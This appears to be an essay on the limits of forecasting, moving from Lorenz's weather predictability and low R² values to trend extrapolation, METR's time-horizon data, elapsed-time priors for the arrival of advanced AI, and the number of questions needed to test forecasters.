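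Weather is the best-known case of a prediction limit explained by a theory. The atmosphere obeys physical laws, so someone with perfect data and unlimited computing power could forecast it indefinitely. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some systems that obey physical laws are still "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Two states that differ by only a small observational error will develop into very different weather.

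Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, explains how errors in weather forecasts grow. When researchers ran early models twice from slightly different starting points, the difference doubled about every four days. In later models it doubled every two to four days. These models left out small-scale motions, in which errors reach their full size within a fraction of a day. These errors then disturb larger patterns and produce temperature errors of about one degree and wind errors of about one metre per second after a day or so. From then on the errors double every three days. At that rate one degree becomes eight in nine days, though growth slows as the errors approach those of a random guess. Lorenz concluded that there seemed to be an "absolute limit of a few weeks" for day-to-day weather forecasts.

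Forecasts have an absolute limit because errors double faster at smaller scales, as *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains. If errors doubled every three days however small they were, there would be no such limit, and measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by ten doublings, or thirty days. But suppose that halving the smallest scale that instruments can observe adds three days, the next halving adds a day and a half, and the one after that adds three quarters of a day. Even an endless series of improvements would then add only six days.

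Strictly speaking, this error is reducible, because perfect data would remove it, but no attainable data would. For the sceptical argument, it would be enough to show that forecasters could not realistically obtain the information needed to remove most of the error, even if the error is reducible in the strict sense. That claim is more defensible, but it needs evidence about how errors arise and grow, which Lorenz had for the atmosphere and which a low R² does not provide.

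The size of the limit has remained uncertain, even with a good theory. Lorenz stressed that the theory shows that predictability is eventually lost, but not how quickly. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar figure of two weeks to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. More recent experiments with detailed physical models put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 days in the tropics. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest, based on simulations of two winter storms, that errors in the large-scale starting conditions, and not only errors that spread up from the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts. If so, better observations of large weather systems could help more than Lorenz's argument implies.

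Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They ran it from 732 starting times in 2020 and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring its forecasts closer to the weather that followed. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and on average they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86%. For 61 of these starting times, they adjusted the conditions to fit up to 32 days of weather, and the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days and some detectable skill for 33.

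The researchers needed to know the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so these are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Nearly all of the 33 days also lie within the period they fitted, so the result resembles a score on training data more than a score on unseen cases. The fit is still an achievement, because there were only about 1.6% as many adjustable starting values as values to reproduce. In the full set of 732 cases, the researchers fitted only 14 days, and the forecasts stayed better than the originals until about day 30. But a forecast that is nearly right on day 14 will stay good for some time afterwards.

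As a more independent test, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the adjustments therefore corrected real errors in the starting data, while others probably compensated for GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such starting conditions in real time remains an open problem.

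Another reason for caution is that GraphCast and similar models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors on which Lorenz's limit depends. Vonich and Hakim suggest that the real atmosphere may also be less sensitive to small scales than meteorologists have believed. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the models' lack of rapid error growth to their training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Models trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no rapid error growth. Models trained on the full data showed error growth much like that in the true system, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

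The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version had useful skill for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2.0, but the growth of small errors in the one-hour version was closer to that in physical models. (A model that takes 24 steps a day also has more chances to compound its own mistakes, which may explain part of the drop.) GraphCast's long forecasts may therefore reflect the smooth atmosphere the model has learned more than the real one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that disagreement with a physical model does not prove a machine-learning model wrong.

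The success of these models also shows that an old estimate was far too pessimistic about prediction from data in general. The estimate was that forecasting weather from past data alone would require about 10^30 years of records, assuming that forecasters searched the records for a day almost identical to today and saw what came next. It may have been reasonable for that method, but current models learn from about 40 years of data and have useful skill for about nine days. They learn a general rule for how weather changes, and can apply what they learn in one region to similar events in another.

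### A perfect forecaster with an R² of 2%

Forecasts could still be useful even if the sceptic is right about everything so far and nearly all of the error is irreducible.

In a hypothetical population, half the people have a 2% risk of some misfortune and half have an 8% risk. A perfect forecaster knows each person's risk exactly, and the rest is chance. The average risk is 5%, so the variance of the outcome is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Each person's risk differs from the average by 0.03, so the forecaster can explain a variance of 0.03² = 0.0009. The R² is 0.0009/0.0475, or about 1.9%. No one could do better, even though the forecaster can distinguish people whose risks differ by a factor of four.

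The same fourfold difference gives very different values of R² depending on how common the event is:

| Risk in the two halves | Average risk | R² of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% and 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.18% |
| 2% and 8% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 20% and 80% | 50% | 36% |

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit per person and reliably prevents a loss of 20. Without precautions, 500 of the 10,000 people will suffer the loss. Protecting everyone costs 10,000 and saves 10,000, so nothing is gained. The forecast explains less than 2% of the variance, but using it to protect only the higher-risk half costs 5,000 and prevents 400 losses worth 8,000, a net gain of 3,000.

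The forecaster still can't tell who will be unlucky. Of the 5,000 people in the higher-risk half, 4,600 would have been fine without the precaution. The forecast would be worthless for a decision that requires near-certainty about one person, such as whether to punish someone for an offence they haven't yet committed. A low R² also doesn't prove that a forecaster is good, because an R² of 1.9% could come from a perfect forecaster in a world where outcomes depend mostly on chance or from a poor one in a world that is easy to predict.

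Forecasts that are weak for single cases can also be very accurate for averages. The earlier Twitter model by Bakshy and colleagues explained only about 34% of the variance in the size of individual cascades. But when they compared average predicted and actual sizes, as Martin and colleagues report, the R² was about 0.98. A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Set the total variance at 1, with 0.34 explained and 0.66 left to luck. In groups of 100 cascades with the same predicted size, the luck largely cancels, and its variance falls to 0.66/100 = 0.0066. The R² for the group averages is then 0.34/(0.34 + 0.0066), which is 0.98. (The group size of 100 is an illustration, not a figure from the study.)

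Averaging works only if each case's luck is independent of the others'. Suppose that 0.10 of the 0.66 comes from something that affects the whole group, such as a news event that distracts everybody. Averaging doesn't reduce that part, so the R² for the groups falls to about 0.76, and larger groups would hardly improve it.

Lorenz raised a similar question about the weather. Even if nobody can forecast individual days a season ahead, someone might be able to forecast whether next winter will be colder than normal. He argued that averages are not predictable indefinitely either, but that their limits may be much longer. Annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. Such forecasts could use sea surface temperature and other influences that change more slowly than the weather.

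He also distinguished forecasts of what will happen from forecasts of what would happen under a stated condition, such as a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. A scientist can estimate the effect of the doubling without knowing whether or when it will occur. Such forecasts can help with planning even when the date is impossible to predict.

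## Whether the argument carries over to the arrival of a technology

Forecasting the arrival date of a technology is a different task from forecasting life outcomes, so the sceptical argument could be sound for life outcomes without carrying over. The Fragile Families Challenge graded predictions for thousands of families, but advanced AI will arrive only once. Some of the differences between the tasks make the date easier to predict, and others make it harder.

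### One date has no variance

Variance measures how much cases differ from one another, so a single date has no variance for a model to explain. A researcher can compute an R² for that date only by choosing a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and using its average as the baseline.

Suppose a forecaster's best guess was 2042 and advanced AI arrives in 2038. If the average for the reference class pointed to 2060, the forecast missed by 4 years and the baseline by 22, so R² = 1 − 4²/22² = 0.97. If the average for another class pointed to 2040, the same forecast and outcome give R² = 1 − 4²/2² = −3.

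Pooling many technologies gives a more stable R², but it still depends on the class of technologies. A method that typically misses arrival dates by five years has an R² of 0.75 in a class whose dates have a standard deviation of ten years, and 0.31 in a class where the standard deviation is six years. A method with an R² of only 0.05 would typically miss by about two years if the dates in its class had a standard deviation of two years.

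Forecasters disagree about which class of past cases advanced AI belongs to. The class might be technologies that became steadily cheaper, grand projects such as fusion power, or earlier promises of human-level AI. A forecaster could also ignore these classes and use only the time researchers have already spent trying to build it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar complaint about estimates of AI risk, which also lack an obvious set of past cases.

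Even a narrow class requires judgement. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were improving at a statistically significant rate. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 they dropped. They judged improvement on each technology's full record, which nobody had at the start. Nuclear power and solar panels both appeared in the 1950s, and for several decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond report that leaving out data hardly changed their basic results. But those results describe how well a falling cost trend continues, and a forecaster must first judge whether a new technology's cost will fall.

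No one can cite a low R² for predictions of when advanced AI will arrive, because there is no agreed set of arrivals from which to compute one. The sceptical argument therefore has to rest on an analogy with predicting life outcomes.

### Individual luck and shared luck

The analogy is weak because the luck that upset predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge was mostly individual, whereas progress in a technology is the combined work of many laboratories, firms and engineers. When one of them fails, another may succeed. Farmer and Lafond accept that events particular to each technology explain why its costs rose or fell in a given year, but they could still forecast the long-term trends without knowing about those events.

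Competition can make a first arrival more predictable too. Suppose ten laboratories are working on advanced AI independently, and each one's success date follows a bell curve centered on 2045 with a standard deviation of five years. The first success would come around 2037 on average, with a standard deviation of only about three years. One laboratory's bad luck has little effect on that date because another laboratory can succeed first.

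Real laboratories are not independent of one another. They buy similar chips, read the same research and depend on the same investors, so a war, a financial crash or a ban could delay all of them at once. They may also all be waiting for the same idea.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can foresee such ideas. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, by which he meant the attempt to predict the course of history scientifically. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* lists five steps in his argument, and the first three bear on technology:

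1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

In the remaining steps, Popper concludes that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore collapses. He believed he had shown this "for strictly logical reasons", as the blogger naimisha_forest quotes him in *Can we predict the future course of history?*. If he was right, the argument would apply to advanced AI regardless of the record of past forecasts.

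Few people would dispute the first premise. The online magazine Mises Wire calls the second premise the key step. The argument for it is that anyone who could fully describe next decade's discovery today would already have made it.

But this reasoning applies to the content of a discovery. It doesn't rule out estimating when a discovery will come, or how much better a product will be by a certain date. A forecaster can predict that solar panels will halve in price within seven years without knowing which manufacturing improvements will be responsible. Farmer and Lafond did much the same for 53 technologies, using only their past costs. Definitions of advanced AI usually specify what it can do and leave open how it works, so a forecaster can estimate when it will arrive without knowing how to build it.

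This reply refutes the claim that prediction is logically impossible, but it doesn't show that forecasts of advanced AI are any good. Farmer and Lafond studied products that already existed and became cheaper. If advanced AI needs a discovery unlike those behind recent progress, a trend may contain no information about when that discovery will come. Popper's premise is much stronger in that case, although a forecaster could still give a probability for each year.

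Popper also argued that watching a single unique process cannot reveal its future. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, he says that watching one caterpillar would not help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. But someone who has seen other caterpillars can predict this, and roughly when the butterfly will emerge, without understanding the biology. Predicting advanced AI in the same way depends on which past technologies are similar enough to it, which is disputed.

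### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike the weather, investors, companies and governments react to forecasts. A forecast that advanced AI is near can attract money that brings the date forward, or frighten governments into delaying it. Some published dates are partly plans. OpenAI, for example, has said it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). A company that falls behind such a schedule can spend more to catch up.

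A forecaster who understands how people will react to a forecast can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose short forecasts alarm governments and delay the technology, so that a forecast of x years leads to arrival after 15 − x/2 years. A forecast of 4 years then leads to arrival after 13, and a forecast of 14 years leads to arrival after 8. A forecast of 10 years leads to arrival after 10, so it is the one forecast that remains correct after governments react.

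An abrupt reaction to forecasts can make every public forecast wrong. Suppose a government will ban the technology if the announced chance of arrival within five years exceeds 50%. Any forecast above 50% triggers the ban and lowers the chance to 10%, while any other forecast avoids the ban and leaves the chance at 90%. A forecaster could still be accurate in private.

Events in 2026 show that such reactions are possible. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Amodei was responding to the incidents rather than to a predicted date, so his call is only indirect evidence that forecasts change policy. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating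 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, perhaps less than a year away. He immediately added that the laboratories could choose to stop, or that others could stop them.

One solution is to forecast the date on the condition that nobody deliberately slows progress, as the AI Futures Project did for a superhuman AI researcher. Its estimate can then be reasonable even if governments intervene. But predicting the actual arrival date also requires forecasting what governments and companies will do, which may be harder.

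### Waiting for a breakthrough

How far ahead anyone could date advanced AI depends heavily on the kind of process that produces it. Suppose it needs a single breakthrough that has a constant 5% chance of happening each year. The chance that it still hasn't happened after t years is 0.95 multiplied by itself t times:

P(no arrival within t years) = 0.95^t

If a technology has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, it has a 50% chance of arriving within about 13.5 years and a 95% chance within about 58. Even a forecaster who knows the yearly chance exactly can therefore offer only a 90% interval of roughly 1 to 60 years. The uncertainty doesn't shrink as time passes, so after twenty years without a breakthrough, the interval for the remaining wait is still roughly 1 to 60 years.

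In practice, nobody knows the yearly chance of success. If 2% and 10% seem equally likely at the start, the upper end of the interval rises to about 114 years. Twenty years without success are then informative, because they raise the probability that the yearly chance is 2%, rather than 10%, from 50% to about 85%.

A process like this also produces a low R² even when forecasting is perfect. Suppose half of a large class of technologies have a 5% chance of arriving each year and the other half have a 10% chance. Their average waits are 20 and 10 years, so knowing which group each technology belongs to explains a variance of 25. Luck within the groups adds an average variance of 235, so the best possible R² is 25/(25 + 235), or about 10%. A forecaster who knows the groups could still tell a government that the chance of arrival within five years is 23% for one group and 41% for the other.

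The total wait is more predictable when a technology needs several breakthroughs, provided that none is especially unlikely. Suppose it needs four, each with a 20% chance per year once the previous one has been made. The average wait is again 20 years, but the 90% interval is now 8 to 37 years, because a slow step is often offset by a fast one. With hundreds of small steps, progress would look like a smooth trend.

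### Extrapolating a trend

If advanced AI arrives when a steady trend crosses a threshold, a forecaster can measure the distance to the threshold and the speed of approach. Farmer and Lafond's study gives some idea of how accurate such extrapolations are. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, the trend continues from the higher cost.

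The forecast extends the average past change into the future. It can go wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the past average was only an estimate of the true rate. Let τ be the number of years ahead, m the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate, and K the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. Then:

expected value of (error / K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket comes from accumulated shocks, and τ²/m from the error in the rate. The fraction in front allows for the fact that K is itself an estimate, which matters mainly when the record is short. Taking square roots gives the typical error, measured in yearly shocks:

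| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 16 | Record of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

When the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, τ²/m is larger than τ, so uncertainty about the rate contributes more error than all the future shocks combined.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by using only the data from before various past dates to forecast later costs that were already known. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Adding one parameter for these runs made the model match the data, though they had chosen its value to fit those same errors. Longer records improved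 the forecasts about as much as the theory implied, up to 16 yearly changes, the most that enough technologies had for the test.

At long horizons, actual progress tended to be a little slower than forecast. The evidence for this bias appears only beyond 11 years, where the data are sparser, but it is a small reason for caution when extrapolating decades ahead.

A different trend rule would probably have produced similar errors. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units produced, rather than from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared it with the time-based rule, often called Moore's law, and found that their errors were nearly always in the same direction and of similar size. Agreement between the two rules is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

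Dividing these cost errors by the yearly rate of progress roughly converts them into errors in dates. The conversion is rough because errors in dates are not symmetrical. The logarithm of the price of solar panels fell by 0.10 a year, with a typical shock of 0.15. Using the version of the model that allows for runs, and the full record of 33 changes, the typical error ten years ahead is about seven and a half years of progress. For transistors, which improved by 0.50 a year with a typical shock of 0.24, it is a little over two years. So when the trend puts a price ten years away, the date could be fairly easy to predict for one technology and very hard for another.

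### METR's time horizon

The trend that forecasters most often extrapolate to advanced AI is METR's time horizon. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", then argues that it provides almost no basis for such extrapolation.

METR times skilled professionals as they complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled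 about every seven months since 2019.

METR (2026) revised its time horizon estimates in January, using a larger set of 228 tasks. The time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole record, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February.

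The remaining calculation is short. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the threshold divided by the current value. A horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, is log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings away from 12 hours, and 2,000 hours, about a year of work, is 7.4 away. Counting from February 2026:

| Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.9 years (January 2027) | 1.8 years (November 2027) |
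| 131 days | 1.4 years (June 2027) | 2.6 years (September 2028) |
| 196 days | 2.0 years (February 2028) | 4.0 years (January 2030) |

All six dates fall within about three years of one another, whereas the 5% breakthrough left an interval of almost sixty years. If this trend leads to advanced AI and continues at roughly its past rate, forecasters can date the arrival far more precisely than the sceptical argument allows.

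The starting value is much less certain than the table suggests. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. The model had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so it had too few failures to establish an upper limit. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A threshold of 167 hours is about ten times that. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take humans eight hours or more, and METR had measured the human time for just five of those 31.

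METR has since extended the test with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and warned that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker on tasks that require judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

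### Disagreement about the rate

METR describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive" to the choice of tasks. Changing the tasks and the testing software in January 2026 cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. On a separate set of real programming problems, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found a doubling time of under three months, compared with seven months for the main trend at the time. Nobody has shown which set of tasks best represents progress towards advanced AI.

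The rate may also be changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express, its central finding was that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

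If that is right, a fixed doubling time may be too cautious, because better AI would keep shortening it. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a critic of such extrapolations, cites a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. Growth that depends on ever-larger budgets must slow when budgets grow more slowly. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though compute is only one of the inputs. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

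Growth could also slow in the near future. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful answers. The author expects growth to slow once this takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets, probably in 2026 or 2027. Because this forecast is about a change in the trend, we can't use the trend itself to confirm or refute it in advance.

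### Disagreement about the threshold

Even if we knew exactly how fast time horizons were growing, we could not predict when advanced AI will arrive without knowing which time horizon corresponds to it, and no one knows that. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to measure. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes people with little prior knowledge of the project, similar to new hires. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, although it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined.

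The measured time horizon also depends on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that when METR first tested the model, its horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The two figures differ by 3.4 doublings.

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is larger still. He estimates from data the companies released that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of this gap is expected, since an expert who knows a project may need only a tenth of the time a capable newcomer would. But he also claims that the gap is widening, because the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the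 time at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

Other figures from OpenAI look much better. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Both accounts may be right. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these percentages, and treating each task as if its length were in the middle of its group's range, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is too crude to be a real estimate, because each curve has only two points and most of the horizons lie outside the measured range. But it shows how success on long tasks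 can improve quickly while reliability on short ones barely changes. A forecaster who thinks advanced AI requires reliability would then see a much slower trend than one who thinks occasional success is enough.

Each doubt about the starting value or the threshold can be turned into a delay by counting doublings:

| Change in the assumption | Doublings | Shift in the date at 89 days | Shift at 196 days |
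|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value of 5 hours instead of 66 | 3.7 | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 80% success instead of 50%, using the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.4 | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |
| A year-long task instead of a month-long one | 3.6 | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |
| Horizons on real work 33 times shorter than on the benchmark | 5.0 | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
| Horizons on the hardest kind of work 1,000 times shorter | 10.0 | 2.4 years | 5.4 years |

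Some rows overlap, so adding them all up would count the same difficulty twice. The table also assumes that every kind of task improves at the same rate, which Naam disputes. If that assumption holds, even large disagreements about the threshold change the date fairly little, because growth is exponential. At the slower rate, a threshold a thousand times higher delays the date by less than six years.

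Farmer and Lafond's results provide a separate check on how far to trust the trend. In their data, a typical yearly shock for a fast-improving technology was about three quarters of a year's progress. If AI is similarly erratic, a forecast that extrapolates a seven-year record to a threshold four years away would typically be off by two to three years, even if the threshold's location were known exactly. AI may not be comparable to transistors and solar panels, however, and its time horizon is improving faster than any of the 53 technologies they studied did.

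All the dates below come from extending the trend without a break. A forecaster who starts from 66 hours, uses the 89-day doubling time and sets the threshold at a month-long task gets June 2026, which has already passed. One who starts from 5 hours, uses a 196-day doubling time and requires year-long tasks in a field where horizons are 1,000 times shorter gets early 2036.

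## What would show that forecasts beat chance

Forecasters who extend METR's trend can get dates from 2026 to 2036, depending on their assumptions. Showing that any such forecast beats chance requires comparing it with a baseline. For a date, that baseline has to spread probability over the years using almost no knowledge of AI.

### A prior that uses only elapsed time

One candidate uses only the time that researchers have already spent. AI got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without producing advanced AI. Assume that advanced AI will arrive eventually, and that 2026 is a random moment in the wait from 1956 until then. The fraction f of the wait that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the whole wait lasts 70/f years. Advanced AI arrives within the next t years if the whole wait is shorter than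 70 + t years, which means that f is above 70/(70 + t). So:

P(arrival within t years) = 1 − 70/(70 + t) = t/(70 + t)

This gives 12.5% for the next ten years, 30% for the next thirty and 50% for the next seventy.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott made this kind of reasoning famous. Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969 and argued that his visit fell at a random point in the Wall's lifetime. The Wall was eight years old, so the formula gives an even chance that it would last between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit. But the formula also gives a seventy-year-old person an even chance of living to 140.

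A later paper with the same main title, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), explains what goes wrong. The rule is correct on average for things that an observer finds in progress without knowing their age. An observer who knows the age must also consider how long such things usually last. The formula then holds only if the share of waits longer than T years halves whenever T doubles. Human lives don't follow that pattern, and nobody knows whether the waits for difficult technologies do.

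The start date is also arbitrary. Someone could count from 1837, when Charles Babbage described a general-purpose mechanical computer, or from 2012, when the current wave of research on neural networks took off:

| Start of the wait | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1837 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 13.7% |
| 1956 | 6.7% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| 2012 | 26.3% | 41.7% | 68.2% |

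Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, examined a close relative of this formula, Laplace's rule of succession, for the funder Open Philanthropy. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and at the start it considers every value of that chance equally likely. After 70 failures it gives t/(71 + t), almost the same as the earlier formula. Davidson found severe problems with applying the rule to AI. One reason to doubt it is that in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first decade.

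Davidson's alternative is a family of rules with four inputs: the start date, the definition of a trial, the chance of success on the first trial, and a number of "virtual successes" that sets how slowly failures lower the estimate. If the first year's chance is 1 in 100 instead of Laplace's 1 in 2, and nothing else changes, the probability for the next ten years is 5.6%.

The definition of a trial can matter even more. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues for counting people instead of years. If the number of people grows exponentially, a typical person lives only about one doubling before the end. Similarly, if the total research effort since 1956 doubles every ten years, a prior that counts effort has a median wait of ten years, compared with seventy for a prior that counts years.

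A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's report, called the framework "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial. That is a serious objection to using the prior to estimate the actual date, but the prior can still serve as a baseline, which only has to be a simple rule that people fix before they know the outcome. Since no start date is clearly right, a convincing forecast should beat versions of the prior with several different start dates.

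A forecast should beat an extrapolation of the trend as well as the elapsed-time prior. Anyone who knew that METR's time horizon had been doubling every few months could easily beat that prior at predicting next year's value. This would show skill compared with someone who knew nothing about AI, but it wouldn't show that the forecaster knew anything beyond the trend.

Even the arrival of advanced AI would settle little about whether forecasts beat chance. The invented forecaster at the start gave 2038 a probability of about 3.6%, while the prior counted from 1956 gives it about 1.05%. If advanced AI arrives in 2038, that favors the forecaster over the prior by a factor of 3.4. Someone who had given the forecaster's method a 20% chance of being the better one should raise that to about 46%.

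### "Unpredictable" does not mean "late"

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that advanced AI isn't necessarily a long way off just because nobody can predict its date. Its example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. The website belongs to campaigners who believe that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on that belief.

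Someone who doesn't know when advanced AI will arrive should spread the probability over many possible dates, including some in the near future. The elapsed-time formula gives a 1% chance of arrival within ten years only if researchers have already failed for 990 years. So anyone who puts the chance at 1% is making a confident prediction and needs evidence for it, such as a known obstacle that will take decades to overcome.

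Ignorance doesn't justify confidently predicting an early arrival either. The prior, counted from 1956, gives a 70% chance that advanced AI arrives after 2056 and a 50% chance that it arrives after 2096.

The government in the earlier example should prepare for advanced AI if the chance of arrival within five years exceeds 5%. The prior gives 6.7% if the wait began in 1956 and 2.6% if it began in 1837, so the decision depends on the choice of start date, which nobody can justify very well. Even if the government refuses to give a number, deciding not to prepare means acting as if the chance were below 5%.

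### How many questions a test needs

Testing skill takes many questions because luck strongly affects the score on any one of them. Suppose a forecaster's Brier score averages 0.18 in the long run and the baseline's averages 0.20, a gain of 0.02. Suppose also that the difference between the two scores on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.15. The average difference over n questions then has a standard error of 0.15/√n.

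A test at the usual 5% level counts the gain as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing, the forecaster needs a true gain 0.84 standard errors larger than that:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15/0.02)² ≈ 440

With only 100 questions, the test would miss this forecaster's skill about three times in four, so failing to find skill in a small sample is very weak evidence that there isn't any.

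Forecasting tournaments are often too small to tell good forecasters apart. In spring 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots' average score was −1.25, where zero is a tie, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the professionals' true advantage is 1.25 points, a tournament would need about 1,650 questions, roughly seventeen times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

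All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between questions is 0.001, it takes nearly 800 of them to provide as much information as 440 independent questions. At 0.002, it takes about 3,700. At 0.01, no number is enough, because even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as 100 independent questions.

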